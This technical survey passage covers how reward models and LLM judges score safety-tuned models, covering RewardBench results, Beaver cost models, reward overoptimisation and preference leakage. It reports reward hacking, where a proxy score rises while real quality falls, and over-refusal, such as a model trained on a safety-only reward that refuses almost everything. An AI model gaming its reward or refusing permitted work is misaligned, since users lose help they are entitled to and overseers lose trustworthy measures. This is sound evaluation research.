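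The researchers also asked GPT-4 and human raters to compare the models, and summarised the comparisons as Elo ratings, which use the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. For helpfulness, the final Beaver model gained 364 points over Alpaca-7B in the human ratings and 245 in GPT-4's. On the usual Elo scale, those gains correspond to expected win rates of about 89% and 80%. For harmlessness, it gained 238 points in the human ratings and 268 in GPT-4's, or about 80% and 82%. The human raters also marked 53% of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful, against 2.5% of the final model's.

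Asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately also made the human labels more consistent. Crowdworkers in the *Safe RLHF* project agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness, but 61.7% of the time when asked for one overall preference.

The same research group later built a larger dataset. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected 166,800 preference comparisons and used them to tune three Alpaca models, then reported two win rates for each tuned model over its starting point. For the model based on Llama 2 7B, the results depended strongly on the training data:

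| Training preferences | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, an earlier dataset, with separate labels | 78.7% | 63.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, one overall preference | 84.3% | 88.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, separate labels | 87.4% | 94.0% |

The model trained on BeaverTails improved much more in helpfulness than in harmlessness, which one combined rate would conceal.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether a reward model and a cost model could replace human evaluators. They collected answers from several chat models, including some unlike those in the training data, and had people judge them. The rankings from the two scores closely matched the human preferences. People also graded the answers for safety, with grades of 3 or lower counting as unsafe, and a cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4. An evaluator can therefore use this cost model to estimate how many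 answers are unsafe, as well as to compare two models.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) used *Safe RLHF* as its baseline. The researchers used their own cost model to label each answer safe or unsafe, then divided the prompts into four groups: both answers safe, both unsafe, only the new model's answer safe, and only the baseline's answer safe. They calculated a reward-model win rate within each group and also obtained win rates from GPT-4.

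Dividing the comparisons by whether each answer is safe addresses the problem of refusals competing with harmful answers. When both answers are safe, neither model can win by giving dangerous help, so the win rate mostly measures helpfulness. An unnecessary refusal belongs in this group and should count as a loss if the reward model scores it as unhelpful. However, the groups depend on the cost model's accuracy. If it labels some useful answers unsafe, those answers drop out of the comparison that matters most for quality.

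Readers also have to check whether a higher score means more or less harm, or they could mistake a safety gain for a loss. In the Beaver cost model, a higher score means more harm, but *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) reverses the sign, so a cost of −4.71 appears in its figures as a harmlessness score of 4.71. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) uses the same cost model for a "safety score" and defines higher scores as safer, which is correct only if the sign is reversed.

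### Open reward models in recent studies

The Beaver models are still in use years after their release. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used them in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* to evaluate TUSA, a method that makes a model safer while it writes, without retraining it. An older method, MARA, uses a very small second model to check every token (a word or part of a word) that the main model writes. TUSA lets the second model intervene only when its confidence is high and the token carries meaning, which skips about half of the checks.

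Their summary is a net preference rate, (wins − losses) / all comparisons, which is zero when the two methods are equal. Adding half of it to 50% gives the win rate with ties counted as half a win, so a net rate of 12% corresponds to a win rate of 56%.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that TUSA improves both safety and general helpfulness, with a gain of up to 15.6% over MARA on safety benchmarks. That figure is an overall preference, and its underlying scores for helpfulness and harmlessness differ. With one version of the Mistral model, TUSA's net rate over MARA was +36.2% for helpfulness but −5.5% for harmlessness. Across five models and three safety prompt sets, TUSA beat MARA on helpfulness in 14 of 15 comparisons and lost to it on harmlessness in 9. The scores support the claim that TUSA answers these prompts more helpfully than MARA, but they don't show that its answers are generally safer.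 TUSA usually scored as more harmless than the base model with no safety method.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM, compared ways of correcting the answers of three base models, which had no safety training. Three of the methods are aligners, separate models that rewrite another model's answer. To measure response quality, the researchers took a majority vote among three newer reward models that rank highly on a public leaderboard: two from the Skywork series and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. A separate panel of three LLM judges chose the response free of harmful content.

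The table gives each aligner's win rate over the original answers, averaged over the three base models. The BeaverTails prompts are about harmful topics, and the TruthfulQA questions invite common misconceptions. The last column gives the corrected answers' average harm score, from 0 (safe) to 1, on a separate set of 313 forbidden requests. The original answers averaged 0.38.

| Aligner | Reward models, BeaverTails | LLM judges, BeaverTails | Reward models, TruthfulQA | LLM judges, TruthfulQA | Remaining harm |
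|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite-aligner | 98.7% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 99.5% | 0.16 |
| w2s-aligner | 92.9% | 95.0% | 79.4% | 89.0% | 0.05 |
| ethical-aligner | 48.4% | 63.3% | 16.7% | 33.2% | 0.09 |

Both panels rank the aligners in the same order, and Azmat and colleagues conclude that granite-aligner gives the best responses on nearly every prompt set. Yet it also left the most harm of the three for every base model, probably because it rewrites only the answers it identifies as harmful. An unchanged answer can't score higher than itself, so a win rate of 98.7% must come almost entirely from rewritten answers. In a separate detection test on BeaverTails, granite-aligner found only 67% of the harmful responses. Its win rate is therefore evidence that its rewrites are good, but is little evidence of how it handles harmful answers it fails to detect.

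The three reward models agreed with one another more than the LLM judges did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43 against 0.28. Alpha, like kappa, measures agreement beyond chance. Alpha was lowest where the corrected answers won most often. Azmat and colleagues take this to mean that judges agree more when an answer still contains harm, but how alpha is calculated could also explain it. If two judges each choose the corrected answer 98% of the time, and their few exceptions fall on different prompts, they agree on 96% of prompts. Chance alone would produce about the same agreement, so alpha is close to zero. Evaluators should report the plain percentage of agreement alongside alpha.

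*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) compares four versions of OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta, using a later version of the OpenAssistant reward model that Bianchi and colleagues had used. The researchers preferred it to an LLM judge or a toxicity filter because they considered it scalable, objective and relevant to the task. They also note that it was trained on judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness, and treat it as a reliable tool for evaluating both. But the model returns a single score, so when the score rises, an evaluator can't tell whether the answers became more useful, safer or both without separating the prompt sets or adding a cost model.

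### Refusal counts and other measures in current practice

Other recent studies measure quality without an open reward model, or use one only for training. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes two ways of rewarding a small chat model during safety training. When the reward depended only on a safety classifier, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing extremely often. Its win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult general prompts, fell only slightly. The second reward penalised excessive refusal and added a score from WorldPM, a preference model. With this reward, the model's safety score rose from about 60 to over 97, and its Arena-Hard win rate improved marginally.

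The researchers found the fault in the first version because they tracked the refusal rate throughout training. There would have been little sign of it in the general win rate alone. Tracking refusals takes very little extra work once a study has generated its answers.

In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), human reviewers separately judged whether each answer was safe, which answer was more helpful, and which they preferred overall, weighing both. The study compares a model trained to refuse with one trained to help as much as it safely can, which often means complying partially. The two were about equally safe, with scores of 0.87 for the refusal-trained model and 0.90 for the other. Reviewers found the second model more helpful and were much more likely to prefer it overall. Counting refusals would have missed part of that benefit, since a brief warning and a detailed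 safe answer can both count as non-refusals.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) uses a Skywork reward model only as a training signal. Its score is averaged with an LLM judge's to reward helpful answers to harmless prompts. To evaluate the finished model, Kim and Kumar measured how often it resisted attacks using harmful prompts and how often it answered safe but alarming prompts from *XSTest* and two similar sets. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a combined score of 0.930, compared with 0.909 for an earlier 7-billion-parameter model.

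The combined score is the quadratic mean, √((safety² + compliance²) / 2), so a high rate on one measure can offset a low rate on the other. A model that refused every prompt would have a safety rate of 1 and a compliance rate of 0, and would score 0.71, slightly above the 0.70 for a model with a rate of 0.7 on both. Kim and Kumar also plot the two rates separately, which is the better basis for comparison.

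The prompt sets from the LLaMA study have also remained in use, though not always with its measures of quality. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) tests whether training on problems with checkable answers weakens a model's safety, and includes several of these sets. It scores harm with a DeBERTa model and with a classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. With both scorers, the base model Qwen2.5-7B's harm scores were highest on the physical-safety prompts and lowest on the hateful and controversial ones. The study used three mathematics tests to check that the model had kept its abilities, but such tests can miss over-refusal, as BoolQ did in the LLaMA study.

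## How the choice of reward model can reverse the result

Two reward models that match human judgments equally often on ordinary answers can disagree almost completely about refusals. Lambert and colleagues measured this in 2024 with the safety section of their benchmark, RewardBench. The reward models they tested are old now, but recent safety papers still use some of them to score answers, and the results show how much a published win rate can depend on the reward model used.

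### What the RewardBench safety tests measure

The safety section has 740 prompts with two responses each. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better response higher, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

In 490 of the pairs, the better response is the cautious one. For 200 of these, Lambert and colleagues paired refusals from GPT-3.5 with dangerous or offensive answers from an uncensored version of the open model Mistral 7B. Another 136 come from Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a responsible model should decline, and 154 use the harmful prompts in *XSTest*. The other 250 pairs use *XSTest* prompts that sound alarming but are safe. In these pairs, the better response answers the question and the worse one refuses, fully or partly. Where no model had refused a safe prompt, the researchers used a one-line stock apology as the refusal.

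The results show three patterns. Some reward models score refusals higher on harmful prompts and answers higher on safe ones. ArmoRM, for example, was right on all the harmful *XSTest* prompts and 87% of the safe ones. Other models, such as Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, favour refusal on nearly all prompts and so have low accuracy on the safe ones. A third group favours compliance. UltraRM-13b is the clearest case, with 95% accuracy on the safe prompts and 18% on the dangerous requests.

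These patterns are rough. UltraRM-13b scored the refusal higher on 66% of the harmful *XSTest* prompts, far more often than on the dangerous requests, so how often it favors refusals depends on the prompts and on how the two responses are written. The paper's full results also list its rate on the dangerous requests as 30% instead of 18%. A difference of a few points between two reward models on such a list means little.

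The average over the whole safety section can hide a strong leaning towards caution or towards answering. A scorer that always favoured the cautious response would be right on 490 of 740 pairs, or 66%, and one that always favoured the answer would be right on 34%. The Beaver cost model from *Safe RLHF* has a higher safety average than OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model, at 81.8% against 75.1%. But the cost model was right on only 35% of the safe *XSTest* prompts, compared with 83% for the DeBERTa model, which makes the DeBERTa model the better choice for anyone worried about over-refusal.

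### One contest, three results

The published accuracies are enough to show a complete reversal. If a model that refuses every prompt is compared with one that answers every prompt on the 404 *XSTest* pairs, the refusing model should win on the 154 harmful prompts and lose on the 250 safe ones. A perfect scorer would therefore give it a win rate of 154/404, or 38%.

The refusing model wins when the scorer is right on a harmful prompt or wrong on a safe one. The Beaver cost model, for which the lower cost counts as the win, was right on 99.4% of the harmful prompts and 35.2% of the safe ones. This gives the refusing model 153 wins on harmful prompts and 162 on safe ones, or 315 in total. The table repeats the calculation for the Beaver reward model, which the same project trained on helpfulness, and for the second version of the DeBERTa model.

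| Scorer | Refusing model's wins on 154 harmful prompts | Its wins on 250 safe prompts | Its overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 154 | 0 | 38% |
| Beaver cost model | 153 | 162 | 78% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa, version 2 | 118 | 42 | 40% |
| Beaver reward model | 24 | 53 | 19% |

With the cost model, refusing everything looks like a large improvement. With the Beaver reward model, the same refusals look like a disaster.

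The DeBERTa model's 40% is close to the correct 38% only because its errors nearly cancel. It scored the harmful answer higher on 36 prompts where the refusal was better, and the refusal higher on 42 prompts where the answer was better. It was wrong on 78 of 404 pairs, nearly one in five, but these errors changed the refusing model's total by only six. They would not cancel on a set of 250 harmful prompts and 50 safe ones, where perfect labels would give the refusing model 83% and a scorer with the DeBERTa model's accuracy on each type of prompt would give it 67%.

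A short formula covers all these cases. Let p be the share of prompts on which the safety-tuned model's response really is better, a the scorer's accuracy on those prompts, and b its accuracy on the rest. Ignoring ties,

measured win rate = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

The measured rate is correct when the tuned model loses as many comparisons through scoring errors as it gains, that is, when p × (1 − a) equals (1 − p) × (1 − b). A scorer can meet this condition on one prompt set and be far from meeting it on another.

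The contest is a hypothetical illustration. Some responses came from several chat models, and others were written by hand or taken from the stock apology. Partial refusals counted as refusals. Bianchi and colleagues used an earlier version of the DeBERTa model in the LLaMA study, so the 77% and 83% accuracies may not hold for their scorer.

A less extreme case still gives conflicting results. Suppose a safety-tuned model refuses half of a set of safe prompts, roughly as the most heavily tuned LLaMA version did, while the reference model answers them all, and each model wins on half of the rest. If the accuracies above held, the tuned model's win rate on this set would be 57% with the Beaver cost model, 36% with the Beaver reward model and 33% with the DeBERTa model. An evaluator using only the cost model would report that the tuned model had improved on these prompts, even though it had become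 less useful on them.

### Training labels and labelling rules

The two Beaver scorers disagree about refusals because one learned from helpfulness labels and the other from harmlessness labels.

A difference in how preference data is filtered can change a reward model's judgments. Lambert and colleagues report that Zephyr-7b-alpha and Zephyr-7b-beta, two chat models that can also serve as implicit reward models, differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data. On the harmful *XSTest* prompts, alpha was right 79% of the time and beta 62%, while their results on the safe prompts were nearly equal. Lambert and colleagues attribute alpha's better safety score to the removal of refusals from the data.

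Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested the effect of training data more systematically by training 120 reward models. They varied the preference data, the training settings and the base model (the language model a reward model starts from). Of the two preference datasets, the Tulu mix has about 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mix has about 80,000 selected from existing collections. Their safety measure is the share of harmful prompts on which the reward model scores a refusal above three compliant answers. For each of five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best reward model trained on Skywork data scored 5 to 9 points higher on this measure than the best one trained on the larger Tulu mix.

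Every preference label also reflects a rule, written or not, about when refusing is right. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) write the rules down in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*. A language model records simple attributes, such as whether the prompt asks for steps and whether the response refuses, and eight fixed rules turn them into a verdict. The verdicts, from best to worst, are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.

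One of these rules assigns the worst label to any informative answer to a how-to request on a sensitive topic. The recorded attributes don't separate dangerous instructions from safe general information, so a careful answer that withheld the dangerous details would rank below a flat refusal. (Lyu and Rahmani use "partial compliance" to mean a reply that neither refuses nor says anything useful, not a careful answer of this kind.) A reward model trained on such labels would probably learn to penalise the careful answer too.

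How a labeller applies the rules can matter, as well as the rules themselves. Lyu and Rahmani trained a chat model on 465 labelled pairs. In one version, the labelling model interpreted each prompt once and used that interpretation for every response. In the other, it interpreted the prompt afresh with each response. The chat model trained on labels from the first method refused 3 percentage points fewer of 1,319 harmless prompts, with no detectable change on toxic ones. The comparison is exploratory, with five training runs, and it concerns a chat model, though a reward model learns from the same kind of label.

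A benchmark's correct answers depend on its own rules. In one example, *RewardBench 2* treats a refusal as the correct response to someone who wants a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. Some developers would want their model to answer, with advice on sterile needles, and a reward model that prefers such an answer would be right for them even though the benchmark marks it wrong.

### The base model

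A reward model also inherits value biases from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word in the model's vocabulary as a possible reply. An earlier study by some of the same researchers included two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma. The top reply was a form of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

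The new study asked 54 versions of the question and used lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. Llama-based reward models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based ones gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as would be expected if it reflected values rather than familiarity with certain words. The effects were of medium size, with group averages differing by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The underlying Llama and Gemma language models showed the same contrast before any reward-model training.

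Those ten reward models differed in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own pairs with identical data and settings. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used either about 77,000 Skywork comparisons or between 13,000 and 106,000 from another collection. In the Skywork run, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models shrank over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. More data narrowed the gap, but a substantial reduction took around 100,000 comparisons. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained in a published Llama and Gemma pair trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although that pair's training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

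This is good evidence that preference training doesn't erase the base model, but it isn't evidence about refusals. The replies were single words, the controlled runs used small models, and the researchers followed only two themes through training.

Malik and colleagues' results bear more directly on safety. When they trained reward models on both datasets combined, safety scores ranged from 79.8% for one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct to 89.8% for one built on Tulu 3 8B. Training settings can change the score about as much. Training the Qwen-based model on Tulu data for two passes instead of one lowered its safety score from 88.0% to 78.4%. An evaluator can't predict how a reward model will treat refusals just by knowing its base model and training data.

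Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. They compared how reward models ranked eight chat models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, for example, ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did. A safety-tuned model and its reference usually share a base, and much of this bias should therefore cancel when the two are compared. The bias matters more in comparisons across model families.

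### Newer reward models

The newer benchmark's safety section has 450 prompts with four responses each, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The 15 reward models in Malik and colleagues' list of top performers scored between 88.4% and 96.9% on this section. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the benchmark overall, scored 96.7%, and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, one of the three scorers in the IBM study of aligners, scored 96.4%. Six LLM judges on the same list scored between 88% and 91%, though the providers' safety filters may have blocked some of the requests.

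By this measure, scorers that favour compliance everywhere have disappeared from the top of the list, but it can't show whether scorers that favour refusal have too. According to Malik and colleagues, every safety item compares one refusal with three compliant answers, and the refusal is always correct. A scorer that preferred refusals to everything would get 100%, and the Beaver cost model would probably do very well. A high safety score on the newer benchmark is therefore no evidence that a reward model penalises over-refusal. The 250 safe prompts in the original RewardBench test for that, so an evaluator still needs them or something similar.

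Two other sections of the newer benchmark are relevant to ordinary prompts. One tests whether a reward model detects that a response has broken an exact instruction, such as to answer without the letter u. The same 15 reward models scored only 35% to 66% on it, so a win rate could easily fail to show that a safety-tuned model had become worse at following instructions.

The other section, Ties, uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. This ability matters for win rates because a lightly tuned model and its reference often give equally good answers. Scores on Ties ranged from 67% to 89%, and the order differed from the overall ranking. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, for example, scored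 92% on safety but had the lowest Ties score of the 15 models.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict agreement with people?

Each benchmark pair has a known right answer, but a safety evaluation has to establish which model people would prefer overall. Lambert and colleagues' full results allow a rough check because, alongside the main tests, they report how often each scorer agreed with human votes on responses to MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions. The table compares this agreement with accuracy on *XSTest* and on Chat Hard, a section of trick questions in which the worse response often reads well but answers a slightly different question.

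| Scorer | Harmful *XSTest* prompts | Safe *XSTest* prompts | Chat Hard | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 100% | 87% | 77% | 68% |
| UltraRM-13b | 65% | 94% | 56% | 66% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa, version 2 | 77% | 83% | 23% | 64% |
| Beaver reward model | 16% | 79% | 29% | 66% |
| Beaver cost model | 99% | 35% | 42% | 47% |

On everyday chat questions, the four general reward models agreed with people almost equally often (64% to 68%), so it made little difference which one did the scoring. Their accuracy varied much more on the trick questions (23% to 77%) and the harmful prompts (16% to 100%). The cost model did no better than chance on the chat questions, which is unsurprising for a model trained to detect harm. Lambert and colleagues left the MT-Bench votes out of their ranking, partly because some reward models may have seen them in training.

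Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a benchmark much closer to the evaluator's problem. It uses 16,038 votes on answers from 20 chat models, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The benchmark checks a reward model against each vote. It also uses the reward model's scores to rank the 20 chat models and compute a win rate for every pair, then measures how well these match the rankings and win rates from the human votes. However, the benchmark excludes potentially harmful conversations, so it can't show how a reward model scores refusals of dangerous requests.

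Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on the human votes in that benchmark. The models' accuracy on the votes had a correlation of 0.89 with their *RewardBench 2* scores, but three very poor models, included for contrast, account for most of it. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlation is about 0.46 without those three and about 0.14 without the next weakest model as well. The 14 better models scored anywhere from 50 to 73 on *RewardBench 2*, but all of them matched between 59.5% and 63.5% of the votes. A benchmark score can therefore rule out a bad reward model, but it is little help in identifying which of several decent ones agrees best with people.

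A reward model that agrees with 62% of single votes can still identify the better model, but it can also reverse the result, depending on where its errors fall. Suppose people prefer the tuned model's response on 60% of prompts. If the reward model is right 62% of the time whichever response is better, the formula gives a measured win rate of 0.60 × 0.62 + 0.40 × 0.38 = 52%, so the tuned model still wins, by a smaller margin. Now suppose the reward model is right on 50% of the prompts where the tuned model's response is better and on 80% of the others. Its overall accuracy is still 62%, but the measured win rate is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 38%, so the other model wins.

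Frick and colleagues also tested pairs in which both answers came from the same chat model and only one was correct. These pairs resemble a comparison between a model and its lightly tuned copy, because both answers have much the same style. Across five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B picked the correct answer 56% of the time and ArmoRM 61%. The Skywork model is among the top performers on *RewardBench 2*, so even a highly ranked reward model can do poorly when the two answers are similar.

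Researchers most often check a benchmark by testing whether its scores predict how useful reward models are for two other jobs. One is best-of-N selection, in which a chat model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers, and *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar link for code and mathematics. The other job is training chat models. Malik and colleagues found that reward models scoring from about 50 to 69 produced equally good chat models, while some with higher scores did worse because they started from a different base model than the chat model. Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and the quality of the chat models trained with them.

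Scoring finished answers is more like best-of-N selection than training, since no model is learning to exploit the scorer. This gives some reason for optimism, but most of the tasks in the best-of-N studies have checkable answers, and the reward model only has to choose among answers from one chat model. Neither study tests whether a reward model can detect when a safety-tuned model has become worse.

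### Choosing a reward model

An evaluator should first check what labels a reward model was trained on. If, according to the documentation, they covered only helpfulness or only harm, the reward model can't serve as a general measure of quality on prompts that one of the compared models refuses. If the documentation doesn't describe the labels, testing the reward model is the only way to find out whether it is suitable.

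The test should include both prompts that should be refused and prompts that should be answered, with separate results for each. The *XSTest* pairs in RewardBench are a convenient start, but they have been public since 2024, and Malik and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned some reward models to the original benchmark. A better test uses fresh prompts, perhaps 100 harmful and 100 safe, and real responses from the models under study. A person marks the better response in each pair. If the reward model agrees with that person on 90 of 100 pairs, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 83% to 94%, which is precise enough to expose a strong leaning toward or against refusal. The pairs should include partial compliance and several styles of refusal, since reward models also disagree about those.

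For ordinary prompts, the Ties score in *RewardBench 2* is more informative than the overall ranking. A reward model's size is a poor predictor of its performance. The top-ranked model, from Skywork, has 8 billion parameters and outscored several models with 27 or 70 billion parameters.

Two or three reward models are better than one, provided they differ in base model and training data. Two versions from the same Skywork series are likely to share their mistakes. Adding a model takes little extra time, because an 8-billion-parameter reward model can process all 1,865 prompts of *RewardBench 2* in about eight minutes on Nvidia's H100 hardware. The study should report the win rate under each reward model separately, since a majority vote would hide a disagreement like the one between 78% and 19%. When the models disagree, reading a sample of the disputed responses will usually show whether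 refusals are the cause.

Evaluators should choose their reward models before scoring any responses and publish the exact version of each. An evaluator who chose afterwards could have reported any of the three results in the *XSTest* comparison, each from an openly available reward model.

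## When the evaluator also shaped the model

Choosing a reward model in advance doesn't protect an evaluation from bias if that reward model, or a closely related one, helped train the model under test. Every reward model overrates some responses. Training for high scores makes those responses more common along with the good ones, and the reward model's scores don't distinguish between the two afterwards because its own errors raised the scores of the overrated responses.

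Random error alone is enough to cause part of the problem. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise that averages zero, and both follow a normal distribution. For a response with score s,

expected quality = average + (s − average) × V(quality) / [V(quality) + V(noise)],

where V is the variance. If the noise has half the variance of the quality, a response that scores 3 points above average is only 2 points better on average. Selecting by score still helps in this case, just less than the scores suggest. It can do real damage once it reaches responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the scores may no longer track quality at all.

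### A proxy score that rises while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used 90% of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chat model against each proxy, by either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, and scored the results with the gold model.

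The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, which is what researchers mean by overoptimisation. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's responses have moved from the original model's. With d as its square root, the gold score R, set to zero at the start, follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

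reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects the early gain and β the damage from overoptimisation, which was smaller for larger proxies. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at 1.0 when the proxy picks from about 150 responses and drops to 0.75 at about 22,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

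One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was 0.90 and its gold score −0.34. An evaluator with only the proxy would have recorded a large improvement. (Single questions are noisy, and the best of 30,000, about a pothole, had a good gold score again.)

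Developers often try to prevent this by penalising divergence from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Later work supports the general pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula, which also includes the amount of preference data, explains 97–99% of the variation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. A gold model can't reveal mistakes in people's own labels, so these experiments leave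 out that source of error.

### Three degrees of dependence

Dependence is greatest when the same reward model is used to train and evaluate the model, as Meta's was for Llama 2. As a check, Touvron and colleagues added a more general reward model trained on open preference datasets and saw no divergence. They suggest that repeated updates may have helped, and the formula above gives this some support. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, raises the final gold score by βd log k.

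A different reward model is only partly independent if it shares preference data or a base model with the one used in training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with five copies of the language model T5, pretrained from scratch with different random seeds. They turned each copy into five reward models using the same preference data. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The researchers then let one reward model pick the best of 64 summaries and had the others score its choice. These are the results for the largest size, with 3 billion parameters:

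| Scorer | Score of a random summary | Score of the chosen summary | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Others from the same pretrained copy | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Others from different pretrained copies | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

The reward model that chose the responses measured a gain almost a third larger than the reward models from other copies did. Even the smallest measured gain may be too high, because all the reward models were trained on the same preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, evaluation with PaLM 2, an LLM judge that was not trained on those data, showed more overoptimisation than evaluation with a larger T5 reward model that was.

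Splitting the preference data helps with part of this problem. In their 2022 study of helpful and harmless assistants, Anthropic's researchers trained one reward model on each half of the data. They used one to train the assistant and the other to evaluate it, and the gap between the two models' scores grew as training went on. Both reward models started from language models with the same pretraining data, so Eisenstein and colleagues think the gap may understate the problem.

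The least obvious dependence arises when a third model supplies training data for both the evaluator and the tuned model. Suppose GPT-4o writes the refusals for a safety-tuning dataset, and the evaluator is a reward model trained on the Tulu preference mix, which GPT-4o labelled. Even though the evaluator wasn't used in the tuning, it may score GPT-4o's habits of phrasing higher, and only the tuned model has learned those habits from the safety data.

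### How much preference leaks through training data

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with LLM judges. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, called a student, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. To calculate the leakage score, the researchers took a judge's win rate for its own student, subtracted the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, and expressed the difference as a percentage of that average.

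For students based on Mistral 7B, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. If the average win rate were 50%, each judge would give its own student 62% and the other student 38%, so the two judges would pick opposite winners. The score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero, so a judge doesn't always favor its own student. The score was 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series as the teacher, and 2.8% when it came from an older series. Leakage grew with the share of the training data that the judge had written, and there was no safe threshold.

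In Bianchi and colleagues' LLaMA study, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the safe replies, and ChatGPT, from the same family, judged the models trained on them. The bias is probably small on ordinary prompts, because the safe replies made up at most 9% of the training data and the reference model was trained on the same ordinary examples.

There is less evidence about reward models themselves. Malik and colleagues found that reward models trained on the Tulu preference data ranked responses from the Tulu chat models higher than reward models trained on Skywork data did. The Tulu data include responses from an earlier Tulu model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores of five reward models correlated with how typical a response was of each of ten language models, measured by the probability that language model assigned to the response relative to the others.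 The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but every reward model, including the later OpenAssistant DeBERTa model, had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models. An evaluator could therefore favour or penalise a tuned model partly because its responses resemble those of its teacher model.

Recent studies of LLM judges differ on how large this favouritism is. *Play Favorites* (2025) finds that GPT and Claude judges favour their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges don't. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with human labels and with six unrelated judges, and finds excess preference for related models in most pairs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detects no extra preference for a judge's own model, and describes the effect across the literature as small, uneven and mostly due to style.

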